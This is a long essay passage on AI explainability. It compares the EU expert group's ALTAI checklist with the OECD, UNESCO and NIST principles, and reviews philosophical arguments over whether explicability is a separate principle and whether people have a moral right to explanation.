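Suppose an employer buys software that scores 2,000 applicants and invites the best fifty to an interview. The supplier trains the recruiters, and the screen shows them the three factors that contributed most to each score. In a questionnaire every few months, nearly all the recruiters say they understand the scores. The employer can truthfully answer yes to both questions, even though the 1,950 unsuccessful applicants get a standard email that does not mention the software.

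That result contradicts the paragraph just above the questions, where the group writes that decisions, as far as possible, "must be explained to and understood by" the people they affect, so that those people can contest them. This is a stronger requirement than in 2019, when the group asked only that decisions be explainable, yet the questions leave out the people affected. The group may have used "users" loosely, but elsewhere in the list it specifies "end-users or subjects".

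The rest of ALTAI covers some of the missing points. Under human agency, the group asks whether subjects know that a result comes from an algorithm, which the employer's standard email does not tell them. Under robustness, it asks whether the organisation tells end-users or subjects how accurate the system is. Under traceability, it asks whether staff can identify the data and the model behind a particular decision. Under accountability, it asks whether subjects can report suspected bias and whether the organisation has planned for redress from the design stage. None of these questions covers whether a rejected applicant can learn the reasons for her own score.

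Even where a question concerns the right people, a "yes" is weak evidence. The organisation assesses itself, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that it choose the questions relevant to its system and add others as it sees fit. An organisation can answer "yes" to the first explainability question even if its explanations don't match what the model does. The second question calls for evidence, but recruiters may believe they understand a score when they don't. The group states in a disclaimer that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

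The list is more useful for prompting debate within an organisation than for settling disputes with outsiders. The group suggests that a mixed team fill it in, including data scientists, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the people who will work with the system. A purchasing officer who has to answer the traceability questions may discover before signing a contract that the supplier keeps no records. The experts had warned in their draft that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes", but the Commission describes ALTAI on its website as a checklist, and an employer could easily treat it as one.

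### Whether explanations earn trust

The group's first reason for requiring explanations, in both 2019 and 2020, is that they build users' trust. In the draft, it had said openly that without trust people might be slow to adopt AI, and Europe would lose some of the economic benefits. According to Loi, 24 of the 52 members represented business and five represented civil society. Critics complained that the group had too little time, with fourteen working groups meeting in parallel. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work, confirms in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the first report took nine months.

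The reception was friendlier than this suggests. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (European Commission, 2019), the Commission reported that stakeholders had on the whole welcomed the practical nature of the guidelines. However, this is the Commission's own summary of feedback on a document it had commissioned, and stakeholders could find the guidelines practical and still doubt that trust is the right foundation for them.

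Loi doubted it because trust and transparency may conflict. Trusting someone partly means relying on them without checking what they do. A woman who trusts her accountant doesn't go through every receipt herself, and if she starts to, he may suspect that she no longer trusts him. Loi thought transparency still had a role, but only a supporting one, since few people will be inquisitive about a system they already trust.

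Loi also complained that the draft left unclear who was supposed to trust whom. An engineer's trust in a model she maintains is different from an applicant's trust in an employer. Companies also retrain their models on new data, which raises the question of whether the result is still the system that people trusted. An employer's explanation of a model may no longer be accurate after retraining.

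Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, reached a similar conclusion after analysing roughly 100 sets of AI guidelines. She found that they link trustworthiness to so many things, from privacy to women's economic empowerment, that the word risks becoming a label for everything good. She also objects on philosophical grounds that people need trust only when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Explanations reduce uncertainty, so they reduce the need for trust. If the applicant had and understood all the information about the scoring model, she would know how it worked rather than having to trust it.

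Reinhardt gives part of the reply in a footnote, noting that someone who knows everything about a model still has to trust the people who build and use it. The applicant might understand the scoring formula perfectly and still depend on the employer to apply it to her as described. The experts make the same point in the introduction to the 2019 guidelines, where they say that trust also concerns the organisations and people around the technology. In the glossary, they acknowledge that we do not usually ascribe trust to machines.

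The guidelines also contain an answer to Loi's point about checking. The experts did not expect everyone to understand AI systems, so they proposed that independent organisations could certify systems as transparent, accountable and fair. The public could then trust a system because somebody competent had examined it, much as passengers trust a lift with an inspection certificate. This is a good reply, but it turns the argument from trust into a case for giving explanations to inspectors. The argument then does little for the applicant, who could trust the certificate without any explanation of her own score.

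A more serious difficulty is that trust is only worth building in systems that deserve it. The explanations in the husky experiment rightly led students to distrust a bad program. If their purpose was to build and maintain users' trust, they failed, and a misleading but reassuring explanation would have succeeded.

The group knew that people can trust AI too much. ALTAI asks whether organisations have procedures to stop end-users from over-relying on a system, and it notes that users' confidence depends on how well their expectations match the system's performance. The trust argument is much more plausible if it means trust in proportion to the system's quality. An organisation that read it this way would have to check whether its explanations make recruiters more sceptical of bad scores, but neither of the two explainability questions covers this.

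The argument from contestation avoids the problem because it does not depend on trust. An applicant who suspects an employer of discrimination has more use for an explanation than one who trusts the employer. A fairly direct test of whether the explanation has served its purpose is whether the suspicious applicant can use it to point out a mistake and get it corrected.

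## OECD, UNESCO and NIST: three other places for explainability

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) combines explainability with transparency in one of its five principles. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also combines them in one of the ten principles in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). NIST, which works mainly on measurement, lists explainability as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. None of these texts is legally binding, although the OECD expects governments that sign up to do their best to carry out its principles.

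### Beside transparency or apart from it

The OECD Council adopted its recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, in May 2019. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it. The OECD (2024) reports that the recommendation had 47 adherents, including the EU, by May 2024. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted their own recommendation in November 2021.

The OECD and UNESCO both list accountability separately, whereas AI4People had included it under explicability. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the material differently, with "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic and "explainable and interpretable" as another.

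When transparency and explainability share a heading, it is easier to satisfy only part of the principle. Suppose a city's benefits office suspends a woman's housing benefit after fraud-detection software flags her claim. The office could publish the software's purpose and error rate, tell every claimant that it uses AI, and report progress on "transparency and explainability" without giving her a reason. NIST lists the two separately, so an assessor would at least have a line for explanations.

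UNESCO guards against this by making explanation a condition of transparency in serious cases. It defines explainability as making the results of an AI system intelligible and giving insight into them, including how each part of the algorithm contributes to the result. UNESCO wants a meaningful explanation whenever a decision's effect on someone is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. Losing housing benefit would surely be such an effect, so the office could not make up for a missing explanation by publishing its source code.

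Read strictly, the definition would require tracing what every part of a large neural network contributes to one result, which nobody can do. UNESCO softens this requirement by saying that results and the steps behind them should *aim* to be understandable, as far as the context requires.

### What the OECD changed in 2024

The OECD asks "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, to provide information for four purposes. It revised the wording in May 2024:

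| Purpose | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Information about AI systems | The same, including their capabilities and limitations |
| Awareness | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, including at work | Unchanged |
| Understanding a result | Enough information for the people affected to understand it | "Where feasible and useful", plain information on the data sources, factors, processes or logic behind it |
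| Challenging a result | Plain information on the factors and logic behind it, for people it harms | Information that enables people it harms to challenge it |

The OECD presented the revision as a clarification of what AI actors should disclose, and it partly is. In the 2019 version, only people who wanted to challenge a result had a claim to know the factors and logic behind it. Now everyone affected does, including claimants whose benefit the office approved, and the list of things to disclose is longer. The revision also adds "content" to the kinds of result covered, which brings in text and images from generative AI.

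The new wording is probably weaker for the woman who lost her benefit, though. It promises plain information about factors only where feasible and useful, so an office with an opaque model could claim that providing it isn't feasible. She could reply with a good argument that she would not have needed under the 2019 wording. The clause on challenging a result contains no such exception, and she can't challenge a fraud flag without knowing what set it off.

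### Who has to answer

Both the benefits office and the company that sold it the software are AI actors. The OECD says only that they should act "according to their respective roles", so each could refer the claimant to the other.

UNESCO is more specific than the OECD. It says people should be able to ask the company or public institution concerned for explanatory information, and to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms. They should also be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. The OECD's principle doesn't include this last step, which matters a great deal to someone who has an explanation and thinks it is wrong.

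NIST's work on explanation contains no comparable claim. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out what an explanation should be like if a system has to give one. Phillips and colleagues accept that some systems may not need to explain their outputs, and they treat laws such as the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as the source of the duty to do so. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022), which was also not binding, came closer to UNESCO's position. Nannini and colleagues report that it called for clear, timely and understandable explanations of automated decisions, suited to the audience and the level of risk.

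### Reasons for requiring explanations

In its commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD aims for people to know when they are dealing with AI and to be able to challenge the outcome. It gives a more commercial reason in the preamble to the recommendation, where it describes trustworthiness as a key factor in the spread of AI and hopes to turn it into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

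UNESCO describes transparency and explainability as often essential preconditions for respecting human rights, because a person who can't effectively challenge a decision may lose her right to a fair trial and an effective remedy. It adds that public scrutiny can reduce corruption and discrimination. Unlike the EU experts, UNESCO also concludes that a lack of transparency limits the areas in which an AI system can lawfully be used. It does not list those areas, but on this view an office that can't explain its fraud flags has a reason to stop using the software, not just to keep better records.

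Phillips and colleagues open with a story about the father of one of them, who had cancer. His oncologist described his condition, went through the options and answered his questions. He felt like a partner in his treatment and trusted it. The story shows why people value explanations, but a charming doctor who was wrong about the disease might have won his trust just as well. One of the four principles they propose addresses this problem.

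### What can outweigh an explanation

The OECD limits its principle to what suits the context and the state of the art. UNESCO also wants explanations to suit the context and the impact of the system. It adds that an organisation might withhold some information because transparency and explainability may have to be balanced against other principles, such as privacy, safety and security.

Suppose the software flagged the claimant partly because a neighbour had reported her and partly because her bank deposits exceeded a certain sum. Naming the neighbour would invade his privacy, and publishing the exact sum would help real fraudsters stay just below it. The office could withhold both and still tell her that her deposits looked too high for her declared income. She could then show that the money was a loan from her sister. UNESCO has no formula for such cases, but balancing here means withholding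 only what the competing principle requires, and some explanation is usually still possible.

Commercial secrecy is neither among UNESCO's examples nor one of its ten principles, so a company in Northpointe's position would have to argue that secrecy protected one of those principles. Phillips and colleagues at NIST make more allowance for commercial secrecy. They count the exposure of intellectual property as a risk that an organisation has to manage, and they note that the risk grows with the number of explanations. One explanation may reveal little, but a competitor who collected thousands could piece together how the system works.

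### Four principles for a good explanation

The OECD asks for "meaningful information" and UNESCO for a meaningful explanation, but neither provides a test for whether something is meaningful. Phillips and colleagues try to provide one. Their four principles describe properties of a system rather than duties to a person.

The first, *explanation*, requires only that the system supply some evidence or reasons for its results or workings, even if they are false or incomprehensible. The second, *meaningful*, requires that the intended audience understand them. What counts as meaningful therefore depends on the audience and its purpose, and it changes as people gain experience with a system.

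The third, *explanation accuracy*, requires the explanation to describe correctly how the system reached its result, whether or not the result is right. Other researchers call this fidelity. When the husky program labelled a dog in the snow a wolf, "because of the snow" was an accurate explanation of a wrong answer. A program could also identify a wolf correctly but cite the shape of its ears when it had relied on the snow. The second program is more dangerous, because the user would see nothing suspicious.

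The fourth principle, *knowledge limits*, requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its answer. Phillips and colleagues imagine a program that identifies birds. It should report that it can't find a bird when given a picture of an apple, and that the picture is too blurred when it can't identify a bird for that reason.

Unlike the others, this principle can prevent a bad decision rather than explain it afterwards. But it relies partly on the system's own measure of confidence, which can be high even when the system is wrong. The husky program had learned to associate snow with wolves, so it might have classified a husky in deep snow as a wolf with high confidence.

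### Short explanations and complete ones

The second and third principles are in tension. A detailed explanation may describe a system's workings accurately but be useless to most of the people who receive it, and making it easier to follow may mean leaving out most of what happened. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague, more simply to a student, and differently again to friends and parents. They also cite the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits the forecasters' reasons but suits people who need to act quickly.

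NIST's conflict concerns the quality of the *explanation*, whereas the EU experts described a conflict between explainability and the accuracy of a model's *predictions*. NIST's conflict arises even when nobody is thinking of changing the model. Choosing a simple model can remove it, because a complete account of a sum with five terms is already short.

For complex models, the conflict is real but narrower than it looks. Phillips and colleagues quote another researcher, Adrian Weller, who likens faithful explanations to the courtroom instruction to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". Brevity sacrifices only the whole truth, and no audience needs a false explanation in order to understand. Suppose the fraud software weighed forty factors and the claimant's deposits mattered far more than the rest. An office that mentions only the deposits has simplified the explanation,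 while one that blames a missing form, which the software never considered, has given her a false one.

The hard cases concern which true details to leave out. Suppose the deposits mattered most to the decision, but the claimant's nationality came a close second. "Your deposits were too high" would be true and easy to understand, but it would hide the fact most likely to make her complaint succeed. An explanation meant for contesting a decision therefore has to include any factor that might be mistaken or unlawful, even if a shorter version would read better. Phillips and colleagues allow for this by tying the right level of detail to the explanation's purpose, but they do not say who decides the purpose. If the office decides, it may prefer an explanation that discourages further questions.

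One remedy is to start with a short explanation and let people ask for more. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could both answer questions about its explanations and ask its own. Chatbots have since made such conversations common. However, Nannini and colleagues warn that a language model's explanations may not be factual, so a chatbot may do very well on the second principle and badly on the third.

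### NIST's framework and its successor

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It lists explainability as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, alongside transparency, reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. An organisation weighs explainability against the other characteristics as it manages risk, because improving it may reduce predictive accuracy or privacy, for example.

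The framework uses little of the earlier work on explanation. Nannini and colleagues found that it refers to NIST's research papers but does not describe methods in detail or set specific requirements for different users. Its practical part divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and explainability appears mainly in a single item under "measure". An organisation following the framework would examine its explanations when it evaluates a system. It would have less prompting to consider who will need an explanation at the outset, when it could still choose a simpler model.

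NIST is now replacing the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Explainability was not on that list. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's name for all AI, not only systems more intelligent than people. The role of explainability will remain undecided until NIST settles the final text.

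### Counting guidelines

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched the web and existing collections, found 84 documents and coded their contents by hand into eleven broad principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, but no principle appeared in all 84. The transparency category included explainability and interpretability along with disclosure and communication, so some of the 73 documents may not call for explanations.

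Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) chose 36 prominent documents for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* instead of trying to find them all. They found the theme of "transparency and explainability" in 94 percent of the documents, but explainability itself in 78 percent, so some of the documents that support openness about AI do not ask for explanations.

Such counts show that the demand for explainability is not a fringe concern, but they are much weaker evidence of moral agreement. By 2020, companies, governments and campaigners all thought the demand worth putting in writing, and an organisation that rejected it would have had to justify doing so.

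The G20 took its principles from the OECD, and according to Floridi and Cowls, the EU's expert group had influenced the OECD, so a survey that includes all three partly counts the same opinion three times. The 2019 survey's sample was also lopsided, with more than a third of the documents coming from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own. UNESCO's recommendation is better evidence of worldwide support, since nearly every government adopted it, though governments can vote for a non-binding text without intending to change much.

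How often documents mention a principle is also a bad guide to its importance. Jobin and colleagues found dignity in only 13 of their 84 documents, but hardly anyone would conclude that transparency matters more than dignity. More likely, authors take dignity for granted or find it harder to turn into advice for a software company.

People may also agree on a word because it avoids a moral question. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article on the 2024 update, explains that the organisation preferred specific terms such as "transparency" and "explainability" to the broader "ethics", because ethics depend on values that differ between cultures. This is sensible diplomacy, but if governments could sign partly because the wording left out their values, their signatures can't show that they share those values.

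Nannini and colleagues studied how official texts from 2018 onwards describe explanations, rather than how often they mention them. They identified common themes and compared these with research on explainability. They listed 32 communications, reports and regulations, in addition to technical standards. They concluded that policies often rest on coarse notions of what an explanation is. Many do not specify what kind of explanation to give, to whom or for what purpose. Even "end-user" is ambiguous, since it can mean the person who operates a system or the one who receives the explanation. The review covers only the EU, the US and the UK and stops in early 2023, when several of the texts were still drafts.

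Vague wording is useful while research is unsettled, because it doesn't tie organisations to methods that may turn out to be unreliable. But it also leaves the choice of method to those who provide the explanation, and Nannini and colleagues expect some of them to choose the easiest option and advertise it as ethical. Governments have a similar freedom. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, which compares AI rules around the world, found that governments share the concerns behind the OECD's principle but impose different requirements to address them. Two countries could cite the same principle, one to require chatbots to identify themselves and the other to require its benefits office to explain its decisions.

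## Is explicability a principle of its own? Objections, replies and a moral right

A year after AI4People proposed explicability as a fifth principle, Robbins (2019) argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the proposal was a mistake. He agreed that a bank should have reasons for refusing a loan, but denied that AI systems in general should therefore be explicable. He also thought that a bank able to check a model's reasons would not need the model.

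### The catch in asking for explanations

Robbins takes the purpose of the principle to be "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. In his usage, a loan officer has such control over a model's result if she can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions need an explanation because they can harm someone. Others do not, whoever or whatever makes them.
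2. A principle that AI systems must be explicable therefore puts the demand in the wrong place, and would rule out opaque systems that do useful work at little risk.
3. When a decision does need an explanation, the explanation must give the considerations behind it, so that a person can check whether they are acceptable.
4. Nobody can make that check without already knowing which considerations are acceptable.
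5. Anyone who knows this can write the considerations into ordinary software, whose rules programmers can read.
6. So wherever an explanation could justify a decision, machine learning is unnecessary.

Robbins calls this a catch-22. He recommends using hand-written rules for decisions that need explaining and opaque models for the rest.

### Decisions and the systems that make them

Robbins thinks requiring AI to be "explicable" is as silly as requiring it of children. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but when she suddenly starts dancing, he doesn't mind if she shrugs and says she doesn't know why.

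The same model may need explaining in one use but not in another. A bank could use one model both to choose who receives a brochure and to refuse mortgages, and it would need to give reasons only for the refusals. Similarly, a hospital could use one model to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, or to tell patients that they have a tumour. The EU experts and UNESCO accept much of this, since they ask for more explanation where more is at stake.

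Robbins replies that once a principle specifies which decisions need explaining, it no longer has anything to do with AI. This is partly right, because a loan officer who refuses people without a computer owes them reasons too. But the bank can ask her for those reasons afterwards. If it plans to use a neural network, it has to arrange another source of reasons before it refuses anyone, or choose a more interpretable model. The requirement to explain certain decisions therefore becomes a design requirement for the systems that make them.

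Robbins's low-risk examples are also less safe than he suggests. One is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. According to the figures he cites, it was 93 percent accurate, against 73 percent for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it cannot cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses would be no better off without it. In a footnote he concedes that operators might come to assume nothing is wrong whenever the software raises no alert.

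Another example is a program that classifies photographs of moles. Robbins says that if the program labels a mole malignant, the only consequence is a biopsy. But a patient whose melanoma it labels harmless may get no biopsy and could die. He is more convincing when he notes that such a program did badly on dark skin and treats this as a problem of performance, which testing can reveal.

### Knowing what counts and knowing how much

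Robbins gives the example of a model that refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood. A loan officer would reject that explanation, but would accept an approval explained by low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. Robbins argues that if the bank already knows these are the right considerations, it can simply program them.

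However, the bank also has to know how much each consideration should count. It may be sure that debts and savings matter without knowing whether someone with large debts and large savings is a safer borrower than someone with neither. Records of past loans can help answer that. The bank could use them to train a model that is just a weighted sum of five terms, and then print the sum on its application form. Robbins overlooks this option because he is concerned with deep learning, where the result is opaque. His conclusion still holds in a weaker form. If a bank can get good predictions from a readable sum, it has little reason to buy a neural network and explain it afterwards.

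With medical scans, the argument fails at a different point. Robbins assumes that anyone who can check the considerations could also program them, but a radiologist can't write down what every tumour looks like. Robbins says much the same about moles, for which doctors have rules of thumb about size, colour and shape but find it hard to describe what makes one look malignant. Recognising a bad reason is easier than listing all the good ones. If a heat map shows that the model relied on a label in the corner of the scan, the radiologist can see that something is wrong.

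An explanation of a model's reading of a scan is better at exposing a bad result than at justifying a good one. Even when the heat map highlights the right patch of tissue, the radiologist still doesn't know whether the model interpreted that tissue correctly.

Robbins also considers reasons that nobody can yet judge. Suppose a model bases a diagnosis partly on the exact colour of a patient's eyes. Researchers could test whether the link is real and, if so, add it to ordinary software. The explanation would then have advanced medicine, but it would not have justified the diagnosis at the time. This is a fair point about justification, but hardly an argument against asking for explanations.

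### Whether the applicant can use an explanation

Robbins thinks explanations should go to the person who uses the system. A patient can't read a heat map of her brain scan, and an applicant told that her debts are too high for her income can't judge whether the bank's limit is sensible.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, objects that Robbins assumes explanations have a single purpose. Users need explanations to decide for themselves whether to follow a system, while the people affected by those decisions need them so that any trust they place in the system is warranted. Cheon adds that an explanation can be necessary for an applicant even if she needs further knowledge to evaluate it.

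Applicants also know things that the bank does not. A woman may not know what debt-to-income ratio is prudent, but she knows that the bank's figure still includes a car loan she paid off in March. Robbins accepts in a footnote that people may need explanations to contest a decision or to do better next time. He treats these as separate ethical goals, so part of the disagreement is about which goals the term "explicability" covers.

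### Four principles or five

Other critics think explanations are important but the duty to give them is not a separate principle. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger made this case for radiology, arguing that the four existing principles already cover what a fifth would require. On their view, preventing harm and doing good already require doctors to explain their reasoning and developers to build systems that doctors can oversee. Respect for autonomy requires an honest conversation in which the patient comes to understand how the doctor assessed her. Justice requires a fair chance to appeal.

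Cortese and colleagues object more generally that if explicability always comes with other principles, it is a condition for fulfilling them and not a principle in itself. AI4People's enabling argument is open to this objection because it justifies explicability by what it does for the other four principles.

Adams replied in 2023 that these critics assume a moral principle must be one of the most general norms. Beauchamp and Childress originally presented theirs as *mid-level* principles, more specific than a moral theory such as consequentialism and more general than a rule such as "obtain written consent". Such a principle is justified if people with rival theories can roughly agree on it and it guides what professionals do. Explicability seems to pass that test. A consequentialist and a believer in strict duties could agree, for different reasons, that it is reckless to treat patients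 with a tool that nobody understands.

Adams also cites a precedent, Joseph DeMarco's 2005 proposal to add a "mutuality principle" to the four principles of medical ethics. Under this principle, people should look for ways to serve all the basic moral values together instead of sacrificing one to another. It is about the other four principles but does not follow from any of them, and Adams thinks the same is true of explicability.

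This reply works well against the claim that a principle can't exist to serve other principles, but less well as a positive case for a fifth principle. Adams acknowledges that Beauchamp and Childress later based their principles on the common morality instead. The mid-level test is also easy to pass. Rival theories would agree that hospitals should calibrate their equipment and keep accurate records, but nobody in this debate proposes calibration as a principle.

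Whether explicability is a principle of its own matters less than the dispute makes it seem. Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, like the four medical principles, so an emergency that leaves no time for explanations could override it. Cheon also says that explicability is a means to autonomy and trustworthiness. The two claims are compatible, just as surgeons have a very strict duty to wash their hands even though the only reason for it is to prevent infection.

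The derivation does affect when the duty lapses. If surgeons had another equally effective way to prevent infection, they could stop washing. Likewise, if a hospital or bank could achieve every purpose of explanations by other means, it would not have to explain anything.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine often has an alternative to explanation, which is to test whether something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps.

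Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) quotes London's conclusion that putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients "whose diseases go undiagnosed". London called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice.

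This argument is strong for scans. If careful trials showed that an opaque program found more treatable tumours than radiologists did, a hospital would struggle to justify to a patient why it had rejected the program for the sake of a better explanation. The argument is weaker for loans because accurate predictions mainly benefit the bank, whereas an accurate diagnosis benefits the patient, and an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses bears much of the harm.

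Even in medicine, accuracy may not be enough, because a model can accurately predict something other than what doctors need to know. Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away people who needed urgent care. London can rightly answer that the hospital should have tested the model for that use, but a readable model might have revealed the problem sooner.

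Testing also can't settle whose values a recommendation reflects. Rosalind McDougall raised this problem about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments. Suppose one drug gives patients four more months on average, while another gives them less time but lets them spend it at home without constant nausea. A ranking by length of survival could pass every accuracy test, because it contains no factual error, and still be wrong for a patient who would choose the second drug.

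One critic of McDougall replied that such a ranking is only advice, not a decision. This answer works if the doctor knows that the system puts survival first and asks the patient whether she does too. The doctor can learn the system's priority from a sentence about what the ranking is meant to achieve, without an account of every calculation in a neural network. McDougall goes further and wants systems that adjust their recommendations to each patient's values.

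### When a better model leads to worse decisions

Buijsman criticises London's argument on its own terms. The final decision is what matters for patients and applicants, and in high-stakes work a person usually makes that decision with the model's help. In one study he describes, 181 professional recruiters each evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Those whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

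People can also ignore good advice. In another study, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who worked alone were right 55.5 percent of the time. Those who saw the answers of a system with 86 percent accuracy were right 53.9 percent of the time, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* makes a similar argument, reversing London's charge. Because the benefits of medical AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, a preference for accurate black boxes could itself be the lethal prejudice. But the recruiting and hotel studies do not prove that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that the common kinds of explanation have made little or no difference to how well people use AI, though he expects better ones to help.

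In the meantime, he suggests arranging the work so that people can explain the *decision* even if nobody can explain the system. In one of his examples, a program for suspected sepsis recommends further tests, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the results, which she understands. In another, a health insurer automatically pays any claim that scores above a threshold. An employee examines the other claims without AI assistance, so anyone whose claim is denied can ask a person for the reasons.

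This puts Robbins's first point into practice without giving up machine learning for serious decisions. It depends on the employee starting afresh, which may be difficult for someone who knows that the software did not approve the claim. It also costs money, and a lender that refuses thousands of people a week may not want to pay for it. Buijsman admits that if an opaque system produced better results even after allowing for human error, those results would count in its favour. The remaining objections would have to rest on what institutions owe the people they make decisions about.

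### A right to understand the rules

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify low-performing teachers, and its scores helped decide which teachers the city fired. The model was complex and its design was secret, and teachers could find nobody who could explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

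Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue for a moral right to explanation, independent of any legal one. She bases it on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which consists of three abilities: representation (having one's interests taken into account when an institution makes its rules), agency (planning one's behaviour to do well under those rules) and accountability (getting mistakes and unfairness corrected). The dismissed teachers could not argue for a better measure, change their teaching to meet the existing one, or show that a score was wrong.

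Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To qualify, it must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would. The burdens it imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the right.

She argues that self-advocacy is important enough to justify a moral right to explanation in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many lenders. Those in charge have power over others' prospects and may use it for bad reasons, or know too little about the people affected. In Kafka's *The Trial*, officials arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge, so he can neither defend himself nor work out how he should have behaved.

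Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people need only evidence of unfair treatment, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency responsible. An applicant with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would probably not have known what to do with it. She would have needed to know what the test was meant to measure and why employers thought it relevant.

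### Which explanations the right requires

Vredenburgh's right requires two kinds of explanation, both based on rules. It does not require an institution to trace one person's file through a model, or usually to reveal what an official was thinking.

A *normative explanation* gives the rule and the main reasons for it. A bank might say that it refuses people whose repayments would exceed two fifths of their income, because many such borrowers have fallen behind. An applicant can then argue that the rule is too strict, or that the bank has misapplied it to her. A *causal explanation* gives the rule and what generally causes the result it rewards. The bank might explain that people who clear their credit cards before borrowing find it easier to keep up repayments, and that its rule takes this into account. That helps her prepare to apply again.

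For scans, the same approach would have the hospital give a patient its reasons for using the software and acting on the results, rather than a heat map she can't read. This avoids Robbins's complaint that explanations are useless to laypeople, but it also doesn't explain to her what the model detected in her own scan.

The hardest part of the argument is how to provide useful explanations at a reasonable cost. A brief explanation may be too crude to help, a detailed one may be incomprehensible, and writing one for each individual would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules in outline and that people should have access to experts, free of charge, who can help apply them. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing.

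An outline of how a system works can help people contest its decisions. Australian government software calculated that many welfare recipients owed money by treating their annual income as if they had earned it evenly over the year. Seasonal workers with months of no income therefore seemed to have claimed too much. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debts were wrong without needing an explanation of their individual cases.

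For a neural network, though, the outline may be only an approximation. Vredenburgh mentions a technique in which engineers build a simpler model with explicit rules and check whether its outputs match the network's. Suppose they match nine times out of ten, and the bank refuses an applicant in the remaining tenth even though she meets every published rule. The explanation doesn't show her the real cause of the refusal, but it gives her strong grounds for complaint if the bank has to honour its published rules or produce a better account.

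Vredenburgh accepts that the right rules out opaque systems when the stakes are high, the institution distributes harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to meet its rules. She allows rougher explanations for benefits that people compete for, as long as the competitors are equally well placed to understand the criteria.

### People are opaque too

One objection is that people often can't explain their decisions either. A loan officer may turn a man down because of his accent and sincerely believe she was worried about his debts. Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions are often not what caused them, and experienced doctors rely on hunches they can't put into words. Requiring more of software than of people looks like a double standard, but if we hold people to the principle of explicability too, much of ordinary medicine seems to violate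 it.

Adams replies that outsiders can often find reasons that the decision-maker can't supply. A radiologist absorbs professional norms in training, and others can study those norms to understand why she found a shadow worrying. A neural network's learned patterns have no such reliable link to standards that a profession has discussed and accepted. This reply is only partly convincing, because a radiologist's training explains why her profession worries about certain shadows, but it doesn't necessarily explain why she missed one, and it won't reveal a private prejudice.

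Vredenburgh's better answer is that her right applies to human bureaucracies too. If an official can't explain a decision, people can complain about that as well, but it doesn't excuse opaque software. She thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because techniques for explaining algorithms are already available and cheap.

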